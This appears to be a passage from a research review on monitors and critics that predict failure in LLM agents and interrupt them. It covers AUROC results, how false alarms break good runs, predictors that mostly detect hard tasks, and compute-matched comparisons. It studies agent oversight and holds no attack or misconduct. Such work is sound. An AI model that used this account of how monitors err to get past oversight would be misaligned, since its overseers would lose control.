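One scaffold used a small critic trained to predict whether a run would fail. On new tasks the critic had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that 94% of the time it gave a random example from a failed run a higher risk score than a random example from a successful one. When the critic predicted failure, the scaffold either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could intervene up to three times in a run of 15 actions.

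The table shows the success rate without the critic, then the rate for the best of four versions with it. HotPotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several articles.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

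The interruptions helped only on ALFWorld, where the agents nearly always failed, so there were few successes to disrupt. Even the best version lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on GAIA by 30 points. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's ability to respond well to a correction matters more than the critic's accuracy. They estimate that even perfect prediction of failure would have raised scores by only 4 to 8 points.

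They recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on 50 tasks before deploying a monitor. In their ALFWorld trial, Qwen3-8B failed 89% of the time, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%. With those values of *r* and *d*, intervention should help if more than 82% of runs fail, and it did help in the trial. But at that failure rate, each pass through 50 tasks contains only five or six successes, so this estimate of *d* is rough. Agents also get different results when they repeat a task without any intervention, which inflates both *r* and *d*. The difference between the overall success rates with and without intervention is more reliable.

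These rates depend on how often a monitor raises an alarm. Let *R* be its recall, the share of failing runs it flags, and *F* its false-alarm rate, the share of good runs it flags. Let *g* be the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run and *b* the chance that it breaks a good one. Then *r* = *R* × *g* and *d* = *F* × *b*.

In this invented example, the monitor flags 80% of failing runs. Interruptions rescue 25% of the failing runs they reach and break 30% of the good ones.

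| Failures per 100 runs without monitor | False-alarm rate | Rescued | Broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 8.0 | 1.8 | +6.2 |
| 40 | 50% | 8.0 | 9.0 | −1.0 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.0 | 2.7 | −0.7 |

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor helps any agent that fails more than about 13% of the time. The same monitor would help the agent in the first row but harm the better agent in the third. Even a perfect monitor would add only ten successes in the first row, because most failing runs would still fail after the interruption.

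These false-alarm rates are per run, and frequent checks raise them quickly. If a monitor checks each run ten times, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, it will interrupt about 40% of good runs at least once.

Narrower triggers can limit the damage. *FIRE* (2026) separates which tasks a rule should cover from when it should act. A rule that covers too many tasks uses tokens and distracts agents that were doing well, while one that acts too late cannot prevent an irreversible action. One of its rules acts only when the agent tries to stop. If the agent has started a server that would shut down with its session, the rule prompts it to restart the server outside that session and test it.

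*AgentTether* (2026) tested interrupting an agent during its second attempt at tasks it had already failed. The comparison version gave the agent guidance from the failed run but did not interrupt the new one. On banking tasks, the interruptions helped in 13 cases and hurt in 3. They made almost no difference on retail tasks and none on airline tasks. An interruption near a required action could make the agent replan when it should have gone ahead.

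### What a failure predictor has learned

A high AUROC can also be misleading because, as Shi and Assunção (2026) point out in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, a predictor can score well by recognising difficult tasks without detecting whether the current run has gone wrong.

Shi and Assunção examined runs by seven models on the same 500 software repairs, keeping the 2,840 runs that were still going after 20 steps. Predictors that read the agent's steps had an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the task reached 0.92. After accounting for the task's difficulty and which model was running, they found that reading the steps did not measurably improve prediction.

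The critic that Vasudev and colleagues trained may have had the same weakness. They tested it on 1,372 samples from only 21 tasks, so differences between tasks could account for much of its score. If the critic mostly detects hard tasks, it will flag runs where a retry is least likely to work.

Failure prediction can still save money by reducing token use. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a system called FailFast–RestartSmart, which stops unpromising runs and restarts them. It used 14.6% to 20.4% fewer tokens while wrongly stopping 5% of good runs. But according to Shi and Assunção, restarting after an alarm raised the success rate by only 0.2 points.

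Their own predictors were simple, and a monitor built on a stronger model might get more information from the steps. Retries could help, because in an older set of repeated runs, 42% of the variation in outcomes came from differences between attempts by the same model on the same task.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Many of these scaffolds give the model extra attempts or extra time to think, which can improve results even if the agent never reconsiders anything. Shi and Assunção illustrate this with two models that solve any given task with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6. Running each model once and keeping any success gives a success rate of 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88%, but running the better model twice gives 91%, so the improvement over a single attempt isn't evidence that switching models helps.

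A fair trial would therefore give the ordinary agent the same extra compute. Few of the trials do.

| Trial | Comparison with similar or greater compute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *CANDID* | Sampling alternatives at every step | 23.5%, against 38.8% when sampling only at loops and claims of completion |
| Xu and colleagues | Up to three reviews of the finished patch | 54.8% and 74.0%, against 68.0% and 80.6% with the gate |
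| Nanda and colleagues | None, but sessions with the observer used fewer tokens | Correctness of the code not measured |
| Wu and colleagues | None | Gain may partly come from extra calls |
| d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro | None | Gain may partly come from extra reasoning |

The evidence is strongest for ECLoop, which also beat the ordinary agent while using fewer tokens. In the experiment on prefix values, restarting agents similarly helped without exceeding their original step budget. A useful comparison for STAR-PólyaMath would give GPT-5.5 about 24 independent calls on each problem and have it choose among the answers.

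### Agents that drop a plan too easily

A scaffold that keeps prompting an agent to reconsider could make it abandon a sound plan. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) studied what happens when an agent loses its stored commitments. The agent played puzzle games whose rules it had to discover. Ordinary code stored the current plan and presented it to the part of the agent that chose actions.

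When Arjmandi removed this record, the agent's rate of abandoning the plan rose from 0 to 1, the maximum. The agent still aimed its actions at the right objects. The result comes from one game with three runs per version, and one run without the record gave no usable value.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because agents in the runs without the record were counted as abandoning plans they had never seen. The software worked out in the background which plan the full system would have adopted, and an agent "abandoned" that plan by acting differently from it. No agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs, so the experiment also does not show that the plans were worth following.

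Fan and colleagues provide better evidence, because their agents could succeed. In one comparison, they tested a scaffold with and without a plan that the model wrote and then saw again on every turn. The smallest model, Nemotron-3 30B, solved 25.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks with the plan and 13.6% without it. Without the plan, it often stopped before editing anything.

Having a plan did not make the two strongest models more accurate. Nemotron-3 550B solved 65.8% of tasks with a plan and 67.8% without one, and Mistral-Medium-3.5 solved 68.6% with and 69.0% without, differences small enough to be chance. But the plan cut their costs by about 30%, largely because they did less checking after an edit. A stored plan can keep a weak agent from giving up, but it can also lead a stronger one to check less. Skipping those checks made little difference in these tasks, though an agent whose plan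 is based on a wrong diagnosis might need them.
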